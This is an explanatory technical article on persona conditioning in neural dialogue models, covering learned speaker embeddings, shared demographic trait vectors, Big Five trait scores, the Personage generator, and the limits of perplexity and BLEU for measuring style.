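# Persona conditioning in neural dialogue models: speaker embeddings, personality traits and control of style

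## Speaker identity, personality and style in a dialogue model

Persona conditioning techniques make a dialogue model, a program that writes replies in a conversation, write like a particular person or kind of person. The model receives an extra input besides the conversation, so the same message can get different replies. This input may be a speaker embedding, a list of numbers fitted to one individual during training, or a few scores for how extraverted, agreeable or anxious the replies should sound.

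Chatbots had characters long before neural dialogue models existed. Sutcliffe (2024), in *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*, points to ELIZA, a 1966 program that played a psychoanalyst, and PARRY, a paranoid chatbot of the 1970s. Programmers wrote the patterns and templates for both by hand. Neural dialogue models, which learn from millions of recorded exchanges between people, appeared around 2015 with no fixed character. The first attempts to give them one date from 2016.

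### How a response generator writes a reply

The neural models of that period treat conversation as a kind of translation. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) recount in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* that researchers in 2011 adapted a translation system to conversation by treating the message as the foreign sentence and the reply as its translation.

The network has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the message one word at a time and looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the word. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. After each word, the encoder updates another vector that summarizes the message so far, and it passes the final summary to the decoder.

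The decoder writes the reply. At each step it computes a score *s* for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(\text{next word} = w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v}}$$

The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder, and repeats the step until it picks a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one computed from the message and from the words already written:

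$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, \text{message})$$

A dialogue model's replies depend on how words are chosen from its predicted probabilities. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, searched for the most probable replies, keeping 200 unfinished candidates at each step. Xing (2018), in *Examining Personality Differences in Chit-Chat Sequence to Sequence Conversational Agents*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, instead sampled each word from the five most probable ones, so the same question could get different answers. Today's large language models still choose one word, or piece of a word, at a time from such probabilities, but they use a single network both to read the input and to write the reply.

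Training uses pairs of messages and replies from real conversations. Each pair is used to adjust all the network's parameters slightly, including the word embeddings, so that the person's actual reply becomes more probable.

### The consensus reply

This way of training suits translation, where a sentence has only a few correct renderings, better than conversation, where different people can correctly give different replies. Asked "How old are you?", one person may say 23 and another 40. A network with no information about who is answering can at best reproduce the proportions of answers in its data. If 9 per cent of the people in the data gave their age as 18 and 8 per cent as 16, a decoder that looks for the most probable reply will answer 18 for every speaker. Li and colleagues call this a "consensus response" of the humans in the training data.

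The consensus reply is often bland. "I don't know" is a plausible answer to almost any question, so its probability stays high whatever the message. One remedy is to generate many candidate replies and rerank them by how well the message can be predicted from each one, which lowers the rank of replies that would fit any message. Gao and colleagues judge that this often reduces blandness but does not eliminate it. The more specific replies it favors still do not reflect a particular speaker.

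Li and colleagues trained a network on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and found that it gave inconsistent answers to questions about itself. Its answer to "How old are you?" was 16, and its answer to "What's your age?" was 18. It gave its home as Los Angeles when asked where it lived, Madrid when asked in which city, and England when asked in which country. It gave its college subject as psychology in one reply and English literature in another. Each answer is plausible on its own, as something a Twitter user might have written. But different wordings of a question produce slightly different summaries in the encoder, which changes the top-ranked reply, and the network doesn't store an age or address that would keep the answers consistent.

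### Facts, style and personality

Li and colleagues define a persona as the character that an artificial agent plays in conversation, with elements that include background facts, language and a way of interacting. Writers on chatbots often use "persona" and "personality" for the same thing. Sutcliffe found authors switching between the two words from one paragraph to the next, and decided to treat them as interchangeable.

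Xing had good reason to separate personality from facts about the speaker. The thesis adopts a psychology textbook's definition of personality as the set of consistent behaviour patterns and inner processes that originate within the individual. Age, gender and nationality may influence personality but are not part of it. A chatbot that gives its age as 16 and then as 18 is therefore inconsistent about a fact, whatever its personality. Style is how something is said, through word choice, sentence structure, hedges such as "sort of", or exclamation marks. A reader may conclude from all this that the speaker is outgoing or nervous, for example, and that impression is the personality the text conveys.

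A dialogue model can succeed at one of identity, personality and style and fail at another. Persona-Chat, a well-known dialogue dataset, defines each character by a few factual sentences, such as being an artist with four children. A model that never contradicts those sentences may still have no distinctive personality or style. A model with no persona can also be consistent if it gives answers that are true of most speakers. Li and colleagues give the example of "I'm not pregnant," which is wrong only for the few speakers who are. A model may also be consistent about some facts but not others. When Li and colleagues gave their model speaker embeddings, one simulated user correctly placed their home in both Jakarta and Indonesia, but also said they were from England, and gave business as their major but psychology as their college subject.

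A sentence can also have a marked style without suggesting a clear personality. Mairesse and Walker's program Personage, used in *Controlling User Perceptions of Linguistic Style* (2011), recommends restaurants in a chosen style. With random settings, it could produce "Err... I am sure you would like Chanpen Thai!", in which the hesitation suggests an introvert and the exclamation mark an extravert, so readers may well disagree about what sort of person would say it.

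The personality that readers infer from a text also differs from the one its writer would claim. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022), a meta-analysis of 31 samples with 85,724 participants, compared personality ratings with counts of words in 52 categories, such as words for negative feelings. The word counts explained on average 5.1 per cent of the variation in self-reported personality, but 38.5 per cent of the variation in personality as judged by observers. Word choice therefore seems to predict a reader's impression much better than it predicts the writer's own view. A chatbot that closely copies somebody's wording could give strangers an impression of that person which the person would not recognise.

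### The Big Five and the questionnaire that raters fill in

Most work on trait conditioning describes personality with the Big Five (OCEAN) traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derive these traits from questionnaires that ask many people about many characteristics. They group the answers that rise and fall together and treat each group as one trait on which everybody has a score. Some researchers reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability.

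Mairesse and Walker's earlier article, *Towards Personality-Based User Adaptation* (2010), gives sample sentences for both ends of each trait, all recommending the same New York restaurant, Chimichurri Grill. The fragments below come from those samples.

| Trait | High scorers | Low scorers | Fragment, high end | Fragment, low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | talkative, sociable | quiet, reserved | "I am sure you would like Chimichurri Grill, you know." | "Chimichurri Grill isn't as bad as the others." |
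| Emotional stability | calm, confident | anxious, oversensitive | "Basically, it's the best." | "I imagine you would appreciate it." |
| Agreeableness | friendly, considerate | suspicious, uncooperative | "I guess you would like it buddy" | "It's damn costly." |
| Conscientiousness | careful, disciplined | careless, disorganized | "Let's see what we can find" | "I am not kind of sure pal." |
| Openness | imaginative, curious | conservative, narrow-minded | "I believe you would love it" | "Err... I am not sure." |

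The emotional stability pair is less convincing than some of the other signs, and ordinary writing offers better evidence for that trait. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, analysed the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers who had also taken personality tests, and found that people high in neuroticism use "sick of" and "depressed" disproportionately often.

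The restaurant sentences also show that a trait affects both content and style. The extravert version goes on to mention the food, the waiters, the district, the cuisine, the price and the atmosphere, while the introvert version stops after one sentence. Personage has settings for how much to say and whether to pick good or bad points, as well as for hedges and exclamation marks.

To find out whether readers perceive the intended trait, Mairesse and Walker used the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003) introduced in *A Very Brief Measure of the Big Five Personality Domains*. It has ten pairs of adjectives, two for each trait, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). For extraversion the pairs are "Extraverted, enthusiastic" and "Reserved, quiet". The second pair describes low extraversion, so the scorer subtracts its rating from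 8 before averaging the two. Ratings of 5 and 2 therefore give (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5.

People normally fill in the TIPI about themselves. Mairesse and Walker adapted it so that judges could rate the speaker of a sentence, and told the judges to imagine that a friend had said the sentence when asked to recommend a restaurant. Three judges gave the introvert sentence in the table an average of 1.00 for extraversion and the full extravert recommendation 6.33. The two samples' openness scores were much closer, at 3.50 and 5.00.

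The test has only ten items, and Gosling and his co-authors say it is somewhat inferior to longer ones. Its scores correlate with those of a longer Big Five questionnaire at .87 for extraversion but only .65 for openness. When judges fail to see openness in a chatbot's replies, the test may be part of the reason.

### Why perplexity and BLEU do not measure style

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so developers mostly track progress with two automatic measures. One is perplexity, the inverse of the probability a model assigns to real text it has not trained on, averaged per word. Lower is better. A perplexity of 40 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones.

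BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores a generated reply by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in a reference reply, usually the one a person gave. Scores run from 0 to 100 per cent, and higher is better.

Perplexity combines everything that helps to predict a word into one number. A model can improve its score by learning that a user lives in Manchester or that she ends her sentences with three exclamation marks, and the score does not separate the two. Perplexity is also computed without generating a reply. Liu and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, left perplexity out of their study of evaluation measures because the model that writes the replies also computes the score.

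BLEU is computed on generated replies, but it measures how closely their wording matches a reference reply, not whether they match the speaker's manner. If the real person wrote "England, you?", then "I'm from England" gets some credit in anyone's voice, while a different answer in exactly the right voice may get none. Human replies also score badly. In one test by Li and colleagues, with up to ten reference replies per message, people scored 6.08 per cent and the team's basic model 5.82, though having one reference fewer slightly lowered the human score. More references would help in general, but not for personas, because extra replies to the same message would have to come from other people, who have their own personas. Li and colleagues therefore used a single reference in their persona data.

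Researchers disagree about how well BLEU measures even general quality. Li and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that it agrees well with human judgement of replies, but Liu and colleagues found that it agrees poorly. Gao and colleagues, two of whom (Gao and Galley) had also worked on the persona paper, answered that Liu's team had compared single sentences, whereas BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets. In dialogue, they report, the correlation with human ratings rises from about 0.1 for single replies to nearly 0.5 for sets of 100. This is a fair defence of BLEU as a rough guide to the quality of replies, but not as a measure of style, because a good reply can be in the wrong voice.

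### Who is speaking, and what the speaker is like

Speaker embeddings and personality trait scores both give the decoder an extra input at every word it generates. A speaker embedding identifies who is speaking. It is trained only to predict that person's words, so it can mix dialect, age, home town and favourite subjects in one vector, with no identifiable part that holds the style. Trait scores describe what the speaker is like. They don't specify facts such as where the speaker lives, but a developer can read them and set them to any value, including those of someone who is not in the training data and so has no embedding.

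Either kind of control is of little use if it works only under the conditions in which it was first demonstrated. One test is a change of conversation partner. Some variation between partners is natural. In the television comedy *Friends*, which Li and colleagues used as training data, Ross often talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend, so a persona that did not vary with the listener would be a poor copy of him. A reliable control would let his tone shift while keeping him recognisable as Ross.

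Retraining a model also changes its speaker embeddings. Each embedding starts as random numbers and is learned with the rest of the network, so a vector from one network has no meaning in another. Developers who retrain have to learn the speakers again, and the results may differ. On scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, speaker embeddings lowered the perplexity of Li and colleagues' model by 7 per cent. Two years later, Xing rebuilt the model, trained it on scripts from the same two series, and got a drop of less than 5 per cent, from 40.68 to 38.78. Xing suspected that the smaller drop was due to the small script collection or to a cut in the film subtitles used for the first stage of training.

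## Conditioning on a learned speaker embedding

In 2016, Li and colleagues introduced the Speaker Model, which learns a vector for each speaker in the training data from that speaker's own replies. During training, the network receives the speaker's ID number along with each reply, and the vector comes to encode whatever about the speaker helps predict the next word. The method requires no written profiles or labels for age, country or temperament.

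### The decoder with a speaker vector

The decoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries two vectors from one word to the next: a cell $c$, which serves as its memory, and a state $h$, from which it computes the score of each possible next word. At step $t$ an ordinary LSTM decoder has two inputs, the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the embedding $e_t$ of the word it has just written. The Speaker Model adds a third, the speaker's vector $v$:

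$$x_t = [h_{t-1},\ e_t,\ v]$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t), \quad l_t = \tanh(W_l x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the three inputs joined end to end, each $W$ is a table of weights, and the functions σ and tanh squeeze each result into a fixed range (0 to 1 for σ, −1 to 1 for tanh). The vector $l_t$ is new material for the memory. The other three are gates: $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, $i_t$ how much of the new material enters, and $o_t$ how much of the memory passes into the state. With ⊙ for multiplying two vectors entry by entry,

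$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot l_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The conversation so far, the previous word and the speaker embedding $v$ determine what the decoder keeps in memory and which word it is likely to write next. Because $v$ enters at every step, it affects the last word of a reply as directly as the first. If it entered just at the start, it could affect later words only through the decoder's memory.

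All speakers share these weights, but each has their own vector $v$. The network has 1,000 cells in each of its four layers, so a speaker's vector has 1,000 numbers, and the 74,003 Twitter users in the main experiment have 74 million between them. These numbers start at random. For each real reply, the network predicts every word in turn, and backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the error. Training then adjusts the shared weights and the vector of the person who wrote the reply, but no other speaker's vector. If a user habitually writes "cheers" where most people write "thanks", the network will at first give "thanks" a higher probability, and each such error moves the user's vector a little towards values that make "cheers" more probable.

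To generate a reply in a person's voice, the program looks up the vector stored under that person's ID and runs the decoder with it. Changing the speaker requires changing only the ID.

### Why similar speakers end up close together

All speakers share the same weights, so two speakers with nearly equal vectors get nearly equal word probabilities in any conversation. Two people who use the same words in similar places need similar corrections during training, so their vectors tend to move towards the same region. Gao and colleagues compare this with word embeddings, noting that neighbouring speakers might both use British English, for instance, or often talk about sport.

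Li and colleagues explain the benefit with two speakers who both sound British. In the training data, somebody asks the first one "Where do you live?" and the answer is "in the UK", but nobody asks the second. Because the two speakers have similar vectors, learning the first speaker's answer also makes "UK" a more probable reply for the second. In another example, a speaker called Rob has a vector close to those of people who often mention England. The model is then much more likely to have him say that he lives in England than in the U.S., even if the U.S. is the more common answer across the whole dataset.

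The model can therefore answer questions that a person never answered, but it guesses from the person's resemblance to other speakers. A Londoner who moves to Spain probably keeps writing much as before, and the model would probably still place him in England, because it infers where he lives from his writing style. Nothing in the output marks the answer as a guess.

Li and colleagues state that the model clusters users by traits such as age and country, but they did not measure the clusters. Their evidence is a sample of replies for ten randomly chosen users. Asked about their home town, some of the simulated users answered England, Manchester or Liverpool, and others Texas or LA. The model without speaker vectors answered Canada. The simulated user from Texas said they had eaten Mexican food for dinner, but another mixed American and British expressions, saying they worked at "a gas station"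 and had eaten "spag bol". Li and colleagues suspect that British users are over-represented in the data. They did not check any of the answers against the real users' lives, which would have been hard for strangers on Twitter.

### Reranking against bland replies

A speaker vector doesn't stop a decoder from answering "I don't know" to everything, so Li and colleagues combined it with a method for reranking candidate replies from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015). That paper had traced the problem to the training objective. Its network, trained on film subtitles, answered "How old are you?" with "I don't know", at an average log-probability of −0.79, while "Twenty-five" scored −1.64 and ranked far lower. (Log-probabilities closer to zero mean more probable replies.) "I don't know" occurs in 0.45 per cent of the sentences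 in those subtitles, a lot for a single phrase.

The remedy is to penalise a reply $R$ for being probable regardless of the message $M$, with a weight λ that sets the size of the penalty:

$$\log p(R \mid M) - \lambda \log p(R)$$

Bayes' rule gives $\log p(R) = \log p(R \mid M) + \log p(M) - \log p(M \mid R)$. After substitution, and without the term $\log p(M)$, which is the same for every candidate reply, the score becomes

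$$(1-\lambda)\log p(R \mid M) + \lambda \log p(M \mid R)$$

The second part asks how well one could guess the message from the reply. "I don't know" gives almost no clue to the question, whereas "Twenty-five" points to a question about age. A second network, trained on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped, supplies this probability. It needs the complete reply, so the decoder first writes a long list of candidates of up to 20 words each, and the program then reorders the list. The Speaker Model uses this version of the score:

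$$\log p(R \mid M, v) + \lambda \log p(M \mid R) + \gamma |R|$$

$|R|$ is the number of words in the reply, and the weight γ offsets the drop in probability that each added word causes. Li and colleagues chose the λ and γ that gave the highest BLEU on held-out conversations.

In the 2015 experiments, which had no speaker vectors, reranking raised the number of distinct words per hundred generated on Twitter from 2.3 to 5.1. Reranking helps only if the list contains something better than the bland reply. It can also weaken a persona, because the reversed network has no information about the speaker and gives higher scores to replies that are specific to the message, whoever's voice they are in. A catchphrase that someone uses in answer to everything would rank lower, although it may identify that person better than any other sentence.

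### Data and automatic scores

The Twitter data consist of 24.7 million three-turn sequences of context, message and reply. Everyone replying had taken part in at least 60 such exchanges in the first half of 2012. Training took about a month on one graphics processor. For the television data, Li and colleagues collected 69,565 turns spoken by 13 main characters of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. That is too little to train a conversational network from scratch, so they first trained one on 60 to 70 million lines of film subtitles. The subtitles do not name the speakers, so they could train the characters' vectors only in the second stage, on the scripts.

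| Data | Measure | Without speaker vector | Speaker Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | −11% |
| Twitter | BLEU | 0.92% | 1.12% | +22% |
| Twitter | BLEU, with reranking | 1.41% | 1.66% | +18% |
| Sitcoms | Perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | −7% |
| Sitcoms | BLEU | 1.60% | 1.82% | +14% |
| Sitcoms | BLEU, with reranking | 1.70% | 1.90% | +12% |

The speaker vector helps in every row, though Li and colleagues say that the gains "are not spectacular". On Twitter, reranking alone raises BLEU from 0.92 to 1.41 per cent, more than twice the improvement from the speaker vector alone, and it doesn't require knowing who is speaking. Li and colleagues conclude that speaker vectors help less with reranking, because both make replies less bland. This conclusion rests partly on an arithmetic error. They report that the vector improves BLEU on Twitter by 11.7 per cent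 with reranking, but a rise from 1.41 to 1.66 is about 18 per cent. In absolute terms, the vector adds slightly more with reranking (0.25 points) than without it (0.20).

### What the vector mixes together

Li and colleagues expect a speaker's vector of 1,000 numbers to encode traits ranging from dialect and register to personal information, but no individual number has a fixed meaning. Multiplying every speaker's vector by the same invertible matrix, and the weights applied to the vectors by its inverse, would change the numbers but leave the network's predictions exactly the same. A designer therefore can't make a speaker sound friendlier by increasing a particular entry.

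Research on identifying authors has also found style mixed with topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that a person tends to write about the same things, so a network that learns to recognise authors may learn their topics instead of their style. By controlling for the conversation the texts came from, they got vectors that represented style more independently of content. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) finds that author vectors do respond to writing style, but calls the automatic separation of style from content "possibly insurmountable". Even function words can depend on topic. In a study of two Greek newspaper writers, cited in Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), topic significantly affected four of ten frequent function words.

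These vectors come from networks that recognise authors rather than imitate them, but the Speaker Model's training does even less to separate style from topic. It doesn't control for topic, and a football fan's interest in football is as useful for predicting the next word as the fan's punctuation.

Vectors for individual users are now routine in personalisation, as *POLAR* (2026) notes. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) gave each person a random vector of 128 numbers and adjusted it so that a fixed large language model could better predict that person's posts. They used no personality labels in training, but afterwards looked for personality in the vectors with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the 128 numbers fitted to predict a label. The labels came from the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people on four either-or scales such as introvert or extravert.

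The probes predicted all four Myers-Briggs scales from the speaker vectors better than chance. Their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was 0.74 for thinking against feeling, 0.69 for extraversion against introversion, and about 0.65 for the other two, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Cho and Cheong found that none of the ten directions along which the vectors varied most between people correlated significantly with any scale. The vectors therefore contain personality information that can be found afterwards with labelled data, but most of the variation between them reflects something else. The labels are also weak evidence, because forum users reported their own types, and Cho and Cheong acknowledge that the Myers-Briggs scheme has less psychometric support than the Big Five.

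### How much text a speaker needs

A speaker's vector changes only when that speaker's replies come up in training, so the vector of someone with few replies stays close to its random starting values. Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Contextual Cues*, learned 300-dimensional vectors for Reddit users to pick the real next comment from among random ones. They included only the 400,000 most active users, each of whom had written at least 922 comments.

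Useful speaker vectors are also hard to learn because a person's traits often correlate with the conversations they join. Someone who replies in a discussion of bicycle repair is probably a cyclist, so a network that already has the discussion as input gains little from a vector encoding the same fact. Al-Rfou and colleagues therefore added a second training goal, to recognise the right comment from its author's vector alone. Gao and colleagues credit this with producing more distinctive vectors.

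Speaker vectors can be useless when there is little text per speaker. *Dialogue History Matters!* (2021) describes a chatbot that selects its replies from existing ones. Its speaker vectors worked better when they were small and when the researchers kept only users who appeared often, which is consistent with there being too little text to train large ones. The final system does not use speaker vectors.

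Researchers have tried to work around the shortage in several ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Personalized Response Generation as Domain Adaptation*, trained a general model and then adapted it to a person's way of responding. Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, faced the same problem with personal word embeddings and built a new user's embeddings from those for the user's gender, age group, location and religion. In dialogue, the two remedies with the most detailed results are learning from a person's other writing and sharing vectors between people.

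### Learning from a person's ordinary posts

Most people on Twitter write many more single posts than replies. In *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017) use these posts to help a dialogue model imitate a particular person. They train two networks that share a decoder. The first is a normal dialogue model, which learns from other people's conversations how to reply to a message. The second is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and it learns from posts by the person being imitated. Training alternates between a batch of conversations and a batch of posts. The encoders are separate because the messages may come from anybody, but the shared decoder learns the person's language.

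The dialogue part of the model was trained on about 4 million exchanges by 7,000 active users. The model then learned to imitate 20 other users from their posts alone, with at least 9,000 posts per user. One version builds a separate network for each person. The other uses a single network for all 20 and gives each person a speaker vector, which is initialized randomly and learned from the posts.

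| Test measure | No data on the person | One network per person | One network with speaker vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.17 | 39.83 | 43.21 |
| BLEU | 1.31 | 1.69 | 2.25 |

These gains are much larger than the Speaker Model's, but the comparison is easier because the baseline was trained on nothing by the 20 people, while the other two models were trained on thousands of their posts. The improvement was largest for users with a marked role or manner, such as a technical support worker and a writer fond of exclamation marks, and small for people who chatted about daily life. When a customer complained of being sent back to the login page, the baseline answered "Ah, ok. Thanks for the info." The model of the support worker apologised and asked whether the customer had cleared the browser's cache and cookies. It had learned both the style of the apology and the knowledge about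 the cache from the worker's posts.

Luan and colleagues also tested fidelity to the target by showing judges five tweets by the real person and asking which system's reply that person was more likely to have written. The network with speaker vectors scored 0.514 against 0.486 for the baseline, a statistically significant but very small difference. They suggest that five tweets may often be too few to reveal someone's style, and that different people can reasonably give the same answer to a dull message. The method also needs a lot of text, though of a kind that is easier to get. Cho and Cheong, whose language model was already trained on other data, needed only 8 to 64 short pieces of writing per person.

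### Sharing vectors across speakers

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits*, learned vectors for traits that speakers share instead of a vector for each individual. The 16 vectors represent two genders, four age bands (by decade of birth) and ten dialect regions, and each is trained on dialogue from all the speakers in its group. Their dataset, PersonalDialog, contains 56 million utterances by 8.47 million users of the Chinese network Weibo, or fewer than seven per person. They left the Speaker Model out of their baselines on the ground that it needs too much dialogue from each speaker.

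The model combines a speaker's three vectors into one, $v_p$. The best version weights the three afresh at every word, so that region can matter for a place name and gender for the phrase before it. The combined vector then acts directly on the word scores:

$$P(\text{next word}) = \text{softmax}\big(a_t W_1 s_t + (1-a_t) W_2 v_p + b\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the decoder's state, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from $s_t$. The word depends mostly on the conversation when $a_t$ is close to 1 and mostly on the speaker's group when it is close to 0. This method worked better than using $v_p$ to influence the decoder's attention over the words of the message.

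Perplexity fell from 84.07 to 78.44. To measure control, Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender, age band and region from 20 utterances at a time. They then generated replies with each trait set to different values and counted how often the classifier's prediction matched the setting.

| Trait | Options | Without traits | With trait vectors | Real people's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
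| Gender | 2 | 50.2% | 77.1% | 90.6% |
| Age band | 4 | 25.3% | 38.9% | 78.3% |
| Region | 10 | 10.2% | 22.2% | 62.0% |

Without the vectors, the classifier does no better than guessing. With them, it identifies gender well, but age and region far less well than in real posts. It also doesn't distinguish replies that state a trait ("I am a girl") from replies that only sound typical of it. Some of the sample replies do differ only in manner. When a post admired a beautiful view, the model replied as a man born in the 1970s with formal thanks and a good evening, and as a man born in the 1990s with a casual invitation to visit.

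Three annotators rated how naturally the replies used the traits, from 1 to 5. The full model scored 3.97 and the model without traits scored 3.89. A model with region as its only trait scored lower, at 3.71. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model forcing the trait into replies that didn't need it.

Unlike the Speaker Model's vectors, these have labels, so a designer can ask for a woman born in the 1990s in a given region. But every such woman gets the same vector, so the method cannot imitate a particular person. Although Zheng and colleagues call gender, age and location "personality traits", none is a trait in the psychologists' sense. They considered the Big Five but decided against it because those traits show only subtly in language and dialogue labelled with them is expensive to collect.

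## Conditioning on Big Five trait scores

A developer can assign trait scores to anyone, but a score such as "extraversion 6.5" doesn't specify how that person writes. Either a person has to decide how an extravert writes, or a program has to learn it from text already labeled with trait scores. Personage began with the first method.

### How Personage turns a trait into a sentence

Mairesse and Walker (2007) described a version of PERSONAGE that had 29 settings and covered only extraversion. The later version has 67 settings and covers all five traits. Each setting is a switch or a number from 0 to 1 that controls one property of the text that a person can name, such as how many facts it includes or whether it contains swearing.

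The program starts with a goal, either to recommend a restaurant or to compare several, and a database of New York restaurants. It first chooses the facts, then picks a pattern for the main claim ("I am sure you would like..." or "...isn't as bad as the others"), and joins the facts with full stops or with words such as "also" and "even if". It then inserts hedges, pauses and exclamations, and finally chooses between synonyms.

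The program inserts phrases into a syntax tree of the sentence, so the result stays grammatical. To add "you know", it finds a main verb and attaches the phrase below it, and a final module adds the commas. To add a tag question to "Chanpen Thai has great food", it copies the verb and its subject, negates the verb, replaces the name with a pronoun and turns the copy into a question, which gives "doesn't it?". It chooses between synonyms by measurable properties such as length and frequency. If the settings ask for a fairly common word of about six letters, it picks "cheap" over "inexpensive" because the length and frequency of "cheap" are closer to the target.

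The first version of the program took its settings from rules that Mairesse and Walker wrote by hand after reading psychological studies of language. Extraverts talk more, so the rules raise the number of facts. Introverts use more negations, so "good atmosphere" may become "doesn't have bad atmosphere". Turning a finding into a rule often took some guesswork. A study may show that extraverts use more words without showing whether they say more things or just repeat themselves, so the extravert rules increase both content and repetition. Some rules, including the one that makes neurotic speakers exaggerate, are not based on any study. The table gives some of the rules for the four traits other than openness.

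| Setting | Speakers for whom the rules raise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | extravert, neurotic | |
| Favourable facts | extravert, emotionally stable, agreeable, conscientious | "the food is good" |
| Repeating the request | extravert, emotionally stable, agreeable, conscientious | "Did you say Cent'anni?" |
| Negation | introvert, disagreeable, unconscientious | "doesn't provide nasty food" |
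| Pauses | introvert, neurotic, unconscientious | "Err..." |
| Swearing | neurotic, disagreeable, unconscientious | "damn expensive" |
| Friendly address | extravert, agreeable, unconscientious | "mate", "pal" |
| Exclamation marks | extravert, unconscientious | |
| Stuttering | neurotic | "it-it-italian" |

Almost all of these markers are associated with more than one trait. A swear word may come from an anxious, hostile or careless speaker, and a reader can tell which only from the rest of the sentence. Extraverts and neurotics both talk a lot, but extraverts mention the good food and neurotics mention the bad atmosphere.

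The program sets most parameters to 0 or 1 for the chosen trait. It then shifts each one at random, with a standard deviation of 15 per cent, because a neurotic character who hesitated the same way every time would soon sound mechanical.

### Predicting the settings from target scores

The hand-set rules produce ten characters, one for each end of each trait. People have a score on all five traits, usually somewhere in the middle, and writing rules for every combination is impractical. Mairesse and Walker therefore trained a second version to predict the settings from target scores.

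Mairesse and Walker had Personage generate 160 texts with random settings and recorded the settings for each. Judges rated every text on all five traits, and another 160 texts for extraversion. Mairesse and Walker then trained a small statistical model for each setting to predict it from the ratings. To write a new text, the program passes the five target scores to these models and generates one text with the settings they predict. An alternative is to generate many texts and keep the one that a scoring model rates closest to the target, but covering all the combinations of settings would take more than 2<sup>67</sup> texts.

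The learned rules are still readable. The model for exclamation marks adds up weighted votes for and against. An extraversion target above 6.42 adds 1.81 to the votes for, an agreeableness target above 5.13 adds another 0.42, and the other three traits have no effect. Stuttering depends mainly on emotional stability. With stability at 1 and the relevant other traits at 4, the model outputs 0.62, above the 0.5 threshold, so the character stutters. With stability at 4, it outputs 0.17 and the character does not stutter. The choice between favourable and unfavourable facts depends most on agreeableness.

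This version can aim at any mixture of scores, but it predicts the generator's settings poorly. When Mairesse and Walker compared predicted with actual settings on held-out texts, the best correlation was 0.47, for the favourable-facts setting, and most were below 0.25. They had few examples for so many settings, and few of the random texts sounded extreme. They also predicted each setting separately, which ignored links between settings such as those for swear words and exclamation marks. Judges found the characters with hand-set settings more extreme than the predicted ones at six of the ten ends of the trait scales.

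### Trait scores in a neural decoder

Both versions of Personage need a handwritten dictionary of sentence patterns for their subject, and neither can chat about anything else. *Neural Response Generation for Customer Service based on Personality Traits* (Herzig, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2017) also uses intermediate settings between the traits and the text, but a neural network learns them. The data were 87,500 Twitter exchanges between customers and 633 customer service agents.

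The trait scores form a vector $p$. A learned layer turns it into 40 features:

$$h = \sigma(Wp + b)$$

Each feature is a weighted sum of the trait scores plus a constant from $b$, passed through σ. The decoder then receives $h$ with every word:

$$s_{j+1} = \text{LSTM}([\phi(y_j),\ c_j,\ h],\ s_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the decoder's state, $\phi(y_j)$ is the embedding of the word just written, and $c_j$ is a summary of the customer's message, recomputed at each step to emphasise the words that matter most for predicting the next word. The 40 features serve the same purpose as Personage's settings, but they have no names. Training finds the weights that best predict the agents' real replies, so one feature may combine apologies with question marks and long sentences, and a developer cannot look up the one that controls swearing.

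In a test on agents who were not in the training data, the trait scores lowered perplexity from 21.04 to 19.64.

The sample replies show that the scores affect more than style. When a customer complained that the service wasn't working, the plain network answered that the company knew of the problem and was fixing it. With agreeableness set high, the reply was "We're here to help! Are you getting any error messages or codes?" The exclamation mark is a change in style, but the offer to look into the problem is a change in content, which a customer might care about more.

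Xing and Fernández (2018), in *Automatic Evaluation of Neural Personality-based Chatbots*, used a simpler connection. They took the Speaker Model and replaced each person's learned vector with one computed from the person's five trait scores $o$, each from 1 to 7:

$$v = W \cdot \frac{o - 4}{3}$$

Subtracting 4 and dividing by 3 turns a score of 1 into −1, a score of 4 into 0 and a score of 7 into 1. The matrix $W$, learned during training, has one row of 1,024 numbers for each trait.

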